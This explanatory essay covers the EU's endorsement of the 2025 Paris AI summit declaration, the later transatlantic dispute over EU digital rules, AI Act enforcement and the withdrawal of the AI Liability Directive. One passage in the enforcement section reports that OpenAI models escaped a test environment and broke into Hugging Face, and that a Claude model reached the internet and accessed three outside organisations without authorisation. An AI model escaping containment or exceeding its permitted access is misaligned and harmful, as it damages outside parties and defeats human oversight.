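# The EU's signature of the 2025 Paris AI summit declaration and what followed from it

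## What the EU signed in Paris and how it came to sign

On 11 February 2025, at the close of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the European Union endorsed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris Statement). Fifty-eight countries also signed it, including China, India and all 27 EU member states. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. The statement has six paragraphs and creates no legal duties. The EU endorsed it nine days after the first bans in its own AI law took effect. Around the same time, the European Commission, the executive that proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, promised to keep that law, cut red tape and mobilise €200 billion for AI.

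### The earlier summits and the AI Act

Paris was the third summit in a series. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It focused on safety, above all the dangers of the most capable models, and 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU signed a declaration in which they warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm". South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) records the EU's part in three Seoul texts: a leaders' declaration, a ministers' statement and a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science.

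France wanted a wider meeting. The Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2024) sets out France's plan for the other EU governments. The five topics are public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, so safety no longer has its own heading. France named three possible main results: a platform to help all countries build AI capacity, more information and investment for environmentally sustainable AI, and clearer, more inclusive global governance. The final text fell furthest short of the plan on governance.

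By then the EU had its own AI law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since August 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices, stay legal but carry the heaviest duties, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Their developers must document them and have a copyright policy, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models were to follow on 2 August 2025, and most of the remaining rules, including the bulk of the high-risk ones, on 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI inside products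 already covered by EU safety rules were to apply from 2 August 2027.

### How the Council authorised the signature

The Commission speaks for the EU abroad, but it cannot sign even a non-binding text on its own authority. In 2013, believing that it could, it signed an addendum to a memorandum with Switzerland without first asking the Council, the institution that represents the member states' governments. The addendum concerned a Swiss financial contribution for Croatia. The Council challenged the signing in court with the support of ten member states, and in July 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision.

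The Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016) gives its lawyers' explanation of the judgment. The Commission had argued that it could sign without approval where the content matched existing EU policy. The Court held that deciding to sign is always policy-making and so belongs to the Council. Even if the negotiators obtained exactly what their mandate asked for, the Council must still judge whether the finished text serves the Union's interests. In practice, this requires two authorisations, one to open talks and one to sign. The administrative routine for both dates from an agreement between the institutions' secretaries-general, which the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017) introduces.

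A non-binding instrument is a political commitment. It creates no obligation under international law, and no court can enforce it. The Paris Statement also has no deadlines, reporting duties or budget lines. By signing it, the EU took a public position. For example, it said it favours a UN scientific panel on AI, so it could hardly oppose one later without explaining why.

The Commission took both steps for Paris, and the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the dates. On 19 November 2024 the Commission sent the Council a note saying it intended to take part in the summit and endorse the resulting statements, which it described as non-binding. On 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. (The ministers who met that day were those for employment and social policy, but the Council is legally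 one body, so any of its formations can take such a decision.) The Commission then brought drafts to the Council's working party on telecommunications on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025. National delegations discussed the drafts and sent written comments. The Commission revised the text in response and submitted a final version on 4 February.

On 5 February the member states' ambassadors in Brussels chose a written procedure, which is a vote by email. The Council's secretariat sent governments the *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (Council of the European Union, 2025), and they had to answer yes or no by noon the next day. The secretariat extended the deadline twice. According to the *End of Written Procedure* (Council of the European Union, 2025), the vote closed at 19:09 on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, with all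 delegations in favour.

Italy voted yes but reserved the right to decide later whether to join the public-interest AI platform, the most concrete project in the text, because "there are not enough details about it available to date". The remark is fair, since the text gave neither a budget nor a legal form for the platform.

### What the text contains

In the final English version, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories affirm six priorities:

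- access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation, with conditions that let it thrive and avoid market concentration;
- deployment that is good for work, labour markets and sustainable growth;
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet;
- international cooperation, for better coordination of governance.

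Hardly any government would object to these aims. The first means of pursuing them is the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which is to support shared digital goods and help with data, model development, auditing, computing power and talent. Its nine founding members include four EU countries (Germany, Finland, France and Slovenia), but not Italy or the EU itself. The signatories also discussed energy, which they described as a first for a summit of this kind, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris. They recognised a need for better knowledge about the labour market and proposed a network of observatories, but did not specify who would host it or how many observatories it would include.

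The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both were already in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had adopted in September 2024.

The Statement has one three-sentence paragraph on trust and safety. In it, the signatories agree that the benefits of AI depend on advancing both, commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and note the voluntary commitments from those meetings. They also undertake to keep addressing risks "to information integrity" and working on transparency. The word "risks" occurs nowhere else in the Statement. A note limits the whole text to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits. The AI Act similarly excludes systems for purely military, defence or national security purposes.

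The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains the draft that governments had in front of them. The Council's secretariat reissued it on 7 February with a small change to the title. Most of the differences between the draft and the final version are trivial. The final version changed "XX countries" to "over 100 countries" and added notes naming the platform's founders and referring to an older UN process on the information society. One sentence changed in substance. In the draft, the signatories declared that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the final text they only take note of "efforts and discussions" in international forums.

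*Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations that met for seven months to map the fields and needs of AI governance. Singh, an Indian official, and Verdier, a French official, chaired the group and published the statement in their own names. Some participants appear to have refused to put their names to it, but the public record does not show who objected.

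The late change is also slightly at odds with the EU's own procedure. When the Council approved the Seoul texts in 2024, it combined both authorisations because the organisers had announced the documents late, and its note allowed further adjustments that did not alter the substance of EU positions. The corresponding note for Paris has no such clause, and neither does the question that governments answered by email. If the Council is supposed to judge the finished text, it judged a different version of this one sentence. Nobody seems to have objected, and there was little reason to, since the change weakened a sentence that was not binding.

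### Who signed

Press reports differed on the number of signatories. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 60 signatories in one paragraph and 64 in another. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported around a hundred countries, which must be the number represented at the summit.

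The French presidency's corrected list, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has 60 entries: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. So 58 and 60 are both right, depending on whether one counts only the countries. The figure of 64 most likely comes from an earlier list in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the policy observatory Digital Watch reproduces on its *AI Action Summit* (2025) page. That list has 73 lines. The first 58 name only 57 countries, because Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing. The next six are international bodies, including the UN, UNESCO and the OECD, and bring the count to 64. The last nine include Sciences Po, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the AI company Hugging Face. The corrected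 list omits all nine and keeps only the two unions from the six international bodies.

All 27 EU member states appear individually on the corrected list and make up nearly half of its countries. They include Italy, whose reservation concerned only the platform. The earlier list counted the member states twice because it also included them in the EU's entry, "European Commission (and the 27 member states)".

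### The refusals and the critics

The British government gave its reasons for not signing on the day. A spokesperson said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but "felt the declaration didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance". The government also thought the text did not address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Downing Street added, in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), that the Statement did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security". Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the explanation almost word for word in a letter to another member of the House of Lords, *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham*, and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at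 the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". But the British complaint about governance has some merit. France had set out to clarify who does what, and the only sentence in the draft that claimed progress on this did not appear in the final version. The complaint about security is harder to assess. The limit to civil uses can't have been a surprise, since it followed the practice of the Bletchley summit, which Britain hosted, and the Seoul summit, which it co-hosted. But the text doesn't address civil products that have consequences for national security, such as a chatbot that helps someone plan a cyberattack.

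Washington gave no official reason for refusing to sign, as Agence Europe noted. The closest it came was Vice President J.D. Vance's summit speech against excessive regulation. A year later Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). American dislike of global governance, which Kratsios voiced openly in 2026, fits the refusal better than that aim does, since the declaration had three sentences on safety and had already moved a long way from safety to opportunity.

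Critics from the AI field objected for the opposite reason. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement on 11 February 2025 and asked governments to address security risks and economic disruption more urgently. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, wrote on social media that science pointed to major risks soon enough that world leaders should be concerned, and that the summit had not taken them seriously enough. Bengio had a particular reason for disappointment, because the Statement does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which he had chaired. Governments commissioned this scientific review at Bletchley, and it came out in January 2025, in time for Paris.

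The organisers answered that AI raises more questions than those discussed at Bletchley. France's plan for the summit, set out in a Council of the European Union note of November 2024, listed the "legitimate risks and concerns" as misinformation, discrimination, citizens' rights, malicious use, lack of transparency and a widening digital divide. France argued that governments had to grasp the technology's potential at the same time. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-chair, made the case for countries outside the rich world, which had the most to lose from being left behind, and also said that AI needed rules in order to move forward. This is a good argument for a broad agenda, and it explains why safety had to be one topic among several. It is a much weaker explanation of why the declaration names only one risk in its paragraph on safety when it has space for linguistic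 diversity and a new set of labour-market observatories.

### What became of the commitments

The platform started during the summit as Current AI, a partnership of governments, philanthropies and companies with $400 million in first commitments and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. It was the only promise in the Statement that had funding from the start. In April 2025 the IEA published a large report on energy and AI and launched an observatory to track the electricity use of data centres. The labour-market network had the weakest start because nobody in particular had committed to building it. The subject returned at the next summit as voluntary principles for retraining workers.

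The General Assembly set up the two UN bodies in August 2025. On 20 February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres announced that the scientific panel had been formed, according to an AFP report carried by TheNigeriaLawyer. The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Global Digital Compact had already promised both bodies, so the Paris signatories can claim little more than having kept up support for them while the US was turning against such institutions.

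Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, spoke in Geneva for the EU and its member states. His speech, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), repeats the Paris language of safe, inclusive and sustainable AI for humanity and the planet, but is far more specific about risk. Viola said that frontier AI was reaching capabilities "unimaginable only a few months or even weeks ago", and listed harms to children, attacks on power grids, growing use of energy and water, financial risks and the threat to creators whose work had trained the models. He called for timely sharing of information and preparedness across borders. He also insisted that the scientific panel, whose preliminary findings the meeting was considering, must work free of outside pressure, because political debate about AI was moving faster than the evidence.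 Seventeen months after Paris, the speech included much of what Amodei and Bengio had found lacking in February 2025, but the EU again proposed no binding international rules.

The fourth summit, between those in Paris and Geneva, was held in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the EU, the US and the UK all endorsed the declaration. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, with all 27 member states again named separately from the EU. Two more countries joined within days, bringing the total to 91 endorsers, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

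The most likely explanation for the American change of mind is the New Delhi declaration's wording, which a government that rejects global governance could sign without contradicting itself. The day before the declaration's release, Kratsios had told the same summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. The declaration does not contain the words "governance", "safety", "risk" or "human rights", all but one of which appear in exactly that form in the Paris Statement, and it does not mention the UN dialogue or panel. It instead includes respect for national sovereignty, "industry-led voluntary measures" and a series of platforms and playbooks that the endorsers mostly "take note" of. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no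 concrete commitments in it.

The EU followed the same procedure for the India summit declaration as for the Paris one. The Austrian Parliament's page *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) records that the Commission's intention to negotiate went to the Council's telecommunications working party in January 2026. The second authorisation was again a written procedure. The draft before the working party on 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text almost word for word, so the softer language was not a last-minute concession. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) nevertheless presented the endorsement as a commitment to "strengthening global AI governance".

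## The American attack on EU rules and the EU's defence of the AI Act

Vice President J.D. Vance and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke less than an hour apart in the same hall in Paris on the morning of 11 February 2025. Vance attacked European regulation, but his specific complaints concerned laws other than the AI Act. Von der Leyen defended the AI Act in a few sentences, and the text of her speech does not mention Vance. Most of the dispute that followed had the same mismatch between what the Americans criticised and what the EU defended.

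### Vance's case

In the transcript *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. His main argument was that AI was just taking off and that restricting it now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He credited America's lead to an open regulatory environment, which had encouraged companies to experiment and invest. By his figures, the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, over half of it probably in the United States. He said Europe was losing industry and reliable power when AI needed both. He also said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and he wanted international rules that fostered AI instead of strangling it.

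Vance's best argument was that the companies asking most insistently for safety rules were often the ones already ahead in the market, so governments should ask whom a given rule would benefit. Compliance has fixed costs, which are a greater burden for a firm of ten people than for Google. This is a fair worry about the AI Act's high-risk rules, which can apply to a start-up selling hiring software as well as to a multinational. It is a weaker objection to the rules for general-purpose models, because the heaviest of these cover only the most powerful models, which the "grad students" in Vance's speech could not afford to train. Some leading companies were also not asking for more rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in Paris that Europeans "don't have to regulate more" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*).

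Vance never named the AI Act or identified a provision of it that he wanted the EU to change, though his warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector" could kill the industry obviously covers it. He did criticise two other EU laws by name. He said the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks, forced American companies to take down posts and police "so-called misinformation". He argued that keeping an adult from an opinion the government disliked was different from protecting a child from an online predator. He also said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, left smaller firms with endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines, so some blocked European users. Some American publishers did so in 2018, though the best-known examples, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, were large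 newspapers.

Vance's threat came just before these examples, when he said that some foreign governments were reportedly thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". Nover (2025) listed the AI Act with the DSA among the laws Vance had criticised, but this is true only of his general remarks. Crofts, Brandstätter and Hersey (2025) stayed closer to the transcript in *EU tech regulators should lay off US companies, Vice President Vance says*, where they identified his targets as content moderation and privacy.

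### Von der Leyen's defence

*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025) is mostly about industry and investment. Von der Leyen said the earlier summits had built a consensus on AI safety, so this one could focus on action. She argued that Europe was not too late, because the frontier kept moving and companies had only begun to adopt AI, which gave Europe an opening in industrial uses where it had data and know-how. She described a European brand of AI built on these applications, cooperation between countries and open-source software. To support it, she offered public supercomputers, gigafactories modelled on the CERN physics laboratory and the €200 billion InvestAI plan.

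Between her remarks on gigafactories and funding, von der Leyen said that AI needed people's confidence and had to be safe. She said the AI Act was meant to provide one set of safety rules for 450 million people "instead of 27 different national regulations". She added that safety was in the interest of business, and that "we have to cut red tape", which she promised to do.

The argument for a single set of rules is sound but limited. A company that sells across the EU would rather study one law than 27, if governments would otherwise have written their own. But this doesn't establish how strict that law should be, and national authorities still enforce much of the Act, so companies may have to deal with 27 regulators applying the same text. The American government could hardly object to the principle of a single set of rules. In December 2025 President Donald Trump, who wanted much lighter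 rules than the EU's, called for "only one rulebook" on AI in the United States and signed an executive order against state AI laws.

Von der Leyen did not explain why safety helps business. In Birchard's *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure* (2025), Carla Hustedt of the German foundation Stiftung Mercator argued that companies buying AI models need to know whether the models are safe, robust or biased, so transparency rules should encourage them to adopt AI. Hustedt also feared that the talk against regulation would lead the EU to stop taking enforcement seriously. Birchard noticed that von der Leyen had used the words "rules" and "regulations" only once. In her speech, von der Leyen said that the AI Act applied throughout the EU but did not explain what it required.

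### Who answered Vance

Vance took the stage at 10:50, after a short talk by President Emmanuel Macron and a longer one by Narendra Modi, according to Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*. He spoke for about a quarter of an hour, and an Associated Press (2025) photograph shows von der Leyen listening. By 11:39, Crofts and colleagues were quoting her promise to cut red tape, so she must have followed him within about half an hour. That left her little time to rewrite a prepared speech, although she could have added a sentence. She did not respond to his criticism, according to heise's *AI summit in Paris*. Vance probably did not hear her, since Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reported that he left after his own speech.

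Vance and von der Leyen met at about 3:15 that afternoon at the American ambassador's residence. Trump had just announced 25% tariffs on steel and aluminium, and von der Leyen had declared that morning that the tariffs would "not go unanswered". She was gentler in front of reporters, picking out Vance's call for optimism and saying the same should go for transatlantic relations, according to Associated Press' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025). Vance spoke of trade, economic issues and security, then sent the press out so that the two sides could have "real conversation". Sanger's pool reports list von der Leyen's trade adviser in the EU's delegation, but not Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. It is unknown whether the two sides discussed AI rules in private.

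Virkkunen was hardly more combative. In Paris she promised to apply the AI Act in a "very innovation-friendly" way and said that EU rules overlapped too much, as Bortoletto (2025) reported in *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence*. Bruegel, a Brussels economic policy institute, called her reply to Vance "timid". Macron came closest to rebutting Vance that day. He agreed about red tape but argued in his closing address that people would reject AI if regulation did not make it trustworthy.

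The Commission gave firmer answers later, about other laws. By March Vance had made a second speech, in Munich, accusing European officials of censorship. That month Michael McGrath, the Irish commissioner, said that the EU was not singling out American companies, as The Irish Times (2025) reported. In April Virkkunen made a similar case for the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms can use their market power. She said in *EU digital rules are fair, because they apply to everybody* (2025) that the laws protected free expression.

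### The memorandum, the letters and the code of practice

American pressure on the DSA had begun before the summit. At the end of January 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Virkkunen about the law's effect on free speech in the United States, according to The European Conservative's *You're "Wrong*. On 21 February Trump signed a memorandum on what he called overseas extortion of American companies. He told his trade officials to consider tariffs in response to digital taxes, fines and other foreign measures, and to look into whether European rules undermined free speech. The White House's accompanying fact sheet named the DSA and the DMA but not the AI Act.

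The AI Act became a direct target in April, when Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The request that the EU not adopt the code as it then stood is the clearest case in the dispute of Washington asking for something specific about the AI Act.

The code is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models. Developers that sign and follow it have a recognised way to show that they comply, while those that refuse must convince the Commission by other means. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and other organisations. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most powerful models,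 developers should assess, before release, dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and should report serious incidents afterwards.

The Commission published the finished code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. Earlier that month it had refused industry requests to postpone the duties for general-purpose AI models, which began on 2 August as planned. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed the code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the provisions on copyright.

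This split does not fit Vance's theory very well. Most of the big American developers accepted the code, as he might have predicted, but Meta, also an incumbent, rejected it. xAI, a newer competitor, accepted the safety part, which should have worried it most if safety rules were meant to keep newcomers out.

### The trade statement, tariff threats and visa bans

On 21 August 2025 the EU and the US published a joint statement on trade that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. They also agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the only specific digital commitments were that the EU would not adopt network usage fees (charges on companies that send a lot of internet traffic) and that neither side would put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement does not mention the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA. The Commission maintained that it had kept its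 digital rules out of the deal. The text supports this, since it does include EU offers to accommodate American concerns about other areas of EU law, namely deforestation and companies' supply chains.

The omission settled little, and four days later Trump threatened substantial new tariffs, and limits on exports of American chips, against countries that kept digital taxes, "digital services legislation" and "digital markets regulations". He asked for these measures to be removed, and the quoted terms point to the DSA and the DMA. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. In November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, went to Brussels and offered a deal on steel and aluminium if the EU took a more balanced approach to its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called this blackmail.

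The next clash was over X, Musk's social network. On 4 December Vance wrote of rumours that the Commission would fine the company hundreds of millions of dollars "for not engaging in censorship" (Dezenski, 2025, *Vance Warns EU Against Fining X Over Free Speech*). The next day the Commission announced a fine of €120 million under the DSA because X had misled users with its paid blue checkmarks, kept an inadequate public record of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. None of these findings required X to delete anything, so Vance's description was wrong, at least about this decision.

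In mid-December the US trade representative went beyond tariffs on goods and threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Mistral was named among the possible targets, although the complaint was again about the EU's treatment of American technology firms in general. On 23 December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of working to censor Americans. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the drafting of the AI Act, but American officials condemned him for his part in the DSA. The Commission denounced the bans and said it would respond "swiftly and decisively" if it had to defend its freedom to regulate.

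The Commission sometimes used the DSA rather than the AI Act even when the subject was an AI product. In January 2026 it opened a DSA investigation into the risks of building xAI's chatbot Grok into X, after users had made sexualised images of real people with Grok. For a year after Paris, the DSA cost American companies money, while the AI Act, which von der Leyen had defended there, did not, though a critic of European rules might well see the two laws as parts of one system.

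### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models had applied for a year before the Commission could punish developers for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, and can fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

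In June, Virkkunen said the AI Act did not need updating for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision (Axios, *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026). The following month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and was on the first published list of Paris signatories. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

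Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen did not name the companies, but told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the world's most advanced models. Five days later she said in Dublin that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. By then the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

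On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies did not immediately comment.

A case would be difficult, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that they could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this some support, because it obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks arising from the models' development as well as their sale or use. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world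 conditions, but an agent's unplanned activity on the internet may not count as such testing, because the Act defines it as something a company sets out to do, and neither company meant its model to attack anyone. The exemption would be easier to overcome if a model involved was already on sale. Timing may matter too, since OpenAI's breach happened after the duties began but before the Commission's powers did.

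An investigation would also be awkward for Washington to attack. The case is about hacking, so the usual charge of censorship would make no sense, and Hugging Face is itself an American company. Washington could still make its other usual complaint, that European fines fall on American technology firms.

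## The promise of simpler rules, from the liability proposal to the Digital Omnibus

Von der Leyen promised in Paris to cut red tape. The Commission took a first step that evening, 11 February, when it published a 2025 work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive among the proposals to withdraw, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*. Nine months later, the Commission proposed delaying a large part of the AI Act.

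### What the liability proposal would have changed

The Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022 as a companion to the AI Act. The Act sets duties that companies must meet before anything goes wrong, while the directive was for people who sue afterwards. It would have left each country's law on fault largely unchanged but altered how a claimant could prove a case. A claimant normally has to prove that the defendant did something wrong and that this caused harm, which is hard when the evidence is inside software that only the defendant can inspect.

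Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would have made easier to pursue. Suppose an employer buys software that scores applicants and automatically rejects those with low scores. A well-qualified woman is rejected within minutes and suspects that the software marks people down for career breaks. Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the developer must keep records of how it built and tested the system.

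She would first ask the developer for those records. If it refused, she could go to court, even before suing for damages, and the judge could order disclosure if she had enough facts to make her claim plausible. The order could cover only what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) explains that if the developer defied the order, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, though the developer could still try to disprove it.

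Suppose the records show that the training data did not meet the AI Act's quality requirements. Under ordinary rules, she would still have to prove that the poor data produced her low score, which might take an expert months. The directive would have let the court presume this link unless the developer disproved it. She would still have had to prove the breach, prove her loss, and show that the score led to the rejection.

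The help had large gaps. If a recruiter had made the decision after looking at the score, the directive would probably not have covered the claim, because it excluded harm from human decisions that AI had merely informed. Belgium objected to this exclusion in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a collection of governments' comments. It quoted the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's warning that companies would have people "rubberstamp" the machine's output. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that judges could have narrowed the exclusion to cases where the human had really exercised judgment.

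Czechia asked how the new presumption would fit with EU equality law, which already eases the burden of proof in discrimination cases. Under that law, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it. The applicant in the recruitment example therefore needed the presumption less than it first appears, at least against the employer. Disclosure would have helped her more, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else.

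### The withdrawal

The directive was in trouble well before the Paris summit. Bertuzzi (2024) wrote in *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive* that its future "now hangs by a thread". Parliament and the governments had put it aside until they finished the AI Act, and the Commission sent them an updated text in July 2024. France recalled in its comments that at a meeting on 17 May 2024, a majority of member states had expressed serious reservations about continuing. It asked again that talks not resume, arguing that French judges could already order disclosure and presume causation. Belgium found the system too complicated for what victims would get out of it, and Czechia thought it hard to judge the need for new rules without any experience of such cases.

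In Parliament the lead negotiator, the German conservative Axel Voss, was still working to pass the directive. On 21 January 2025 he set out a timetable for adoption by February 2026, and a six-week consultation began on 3 February, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). But the text had met opposition in the internal market committee on 28 January, as Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports. Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting the committee's opinion, rejected it outright, and the liberal Svenja Hahn called it "profoundly unnecessary". The social democrats and the radical left supported it. Even Voss said that Parliament would consider dropping the directive if it could not be made useful to businesses, consumers or governments.

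The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason for the withdrawal and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič added that Parliament and the Council could still persuade the Commission to keep the proposal if they committed to working on it. Voss called the plan a strategic mistake that would leave "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech" (Kroet, in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*).

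In April Voss and Brando Benifei, a social democrat who had helped negotiate the AI Act, wrote to the Commission. They argued, according to Nannini, that negotiators had taken safeguards out of the Act on the promise that the directive would cover them, and they asked for new liability rules in the coming digital package. But the internal market committee called for the proposal to be rejected in its opinion of May 2025. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). The digital package appeared six weeks later without any liability rules for AI, and the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page lists no successor to the proposal.

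People harmed by AI still have the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024 and member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and now treats software, including AI, as a product. It also has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* points out that manufacturers remain responsible for software after selling it, so they have to keep monitoring it.

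The difference is in the kinds of harm covered. The revised directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but Verfassungsblog notes that it leaves out purely financial loss and violations of personality rights. A patient hurt by a faulty diagnostic system can claim under it, but the woman with the low score must rely on equality law, data protection law and her country's ordinary rules on fault. The AI Act lets her seek an explanation and complain to an authority, but it gives her no claim for damages.

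### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to its digital laws, covering privacy, cybersecurity, data and AI. Parliament and the Council handled the AI part separately and quickly, because the main high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date. The other parts were still under negotiation then, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

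The dates in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compare with the original ones as follows:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
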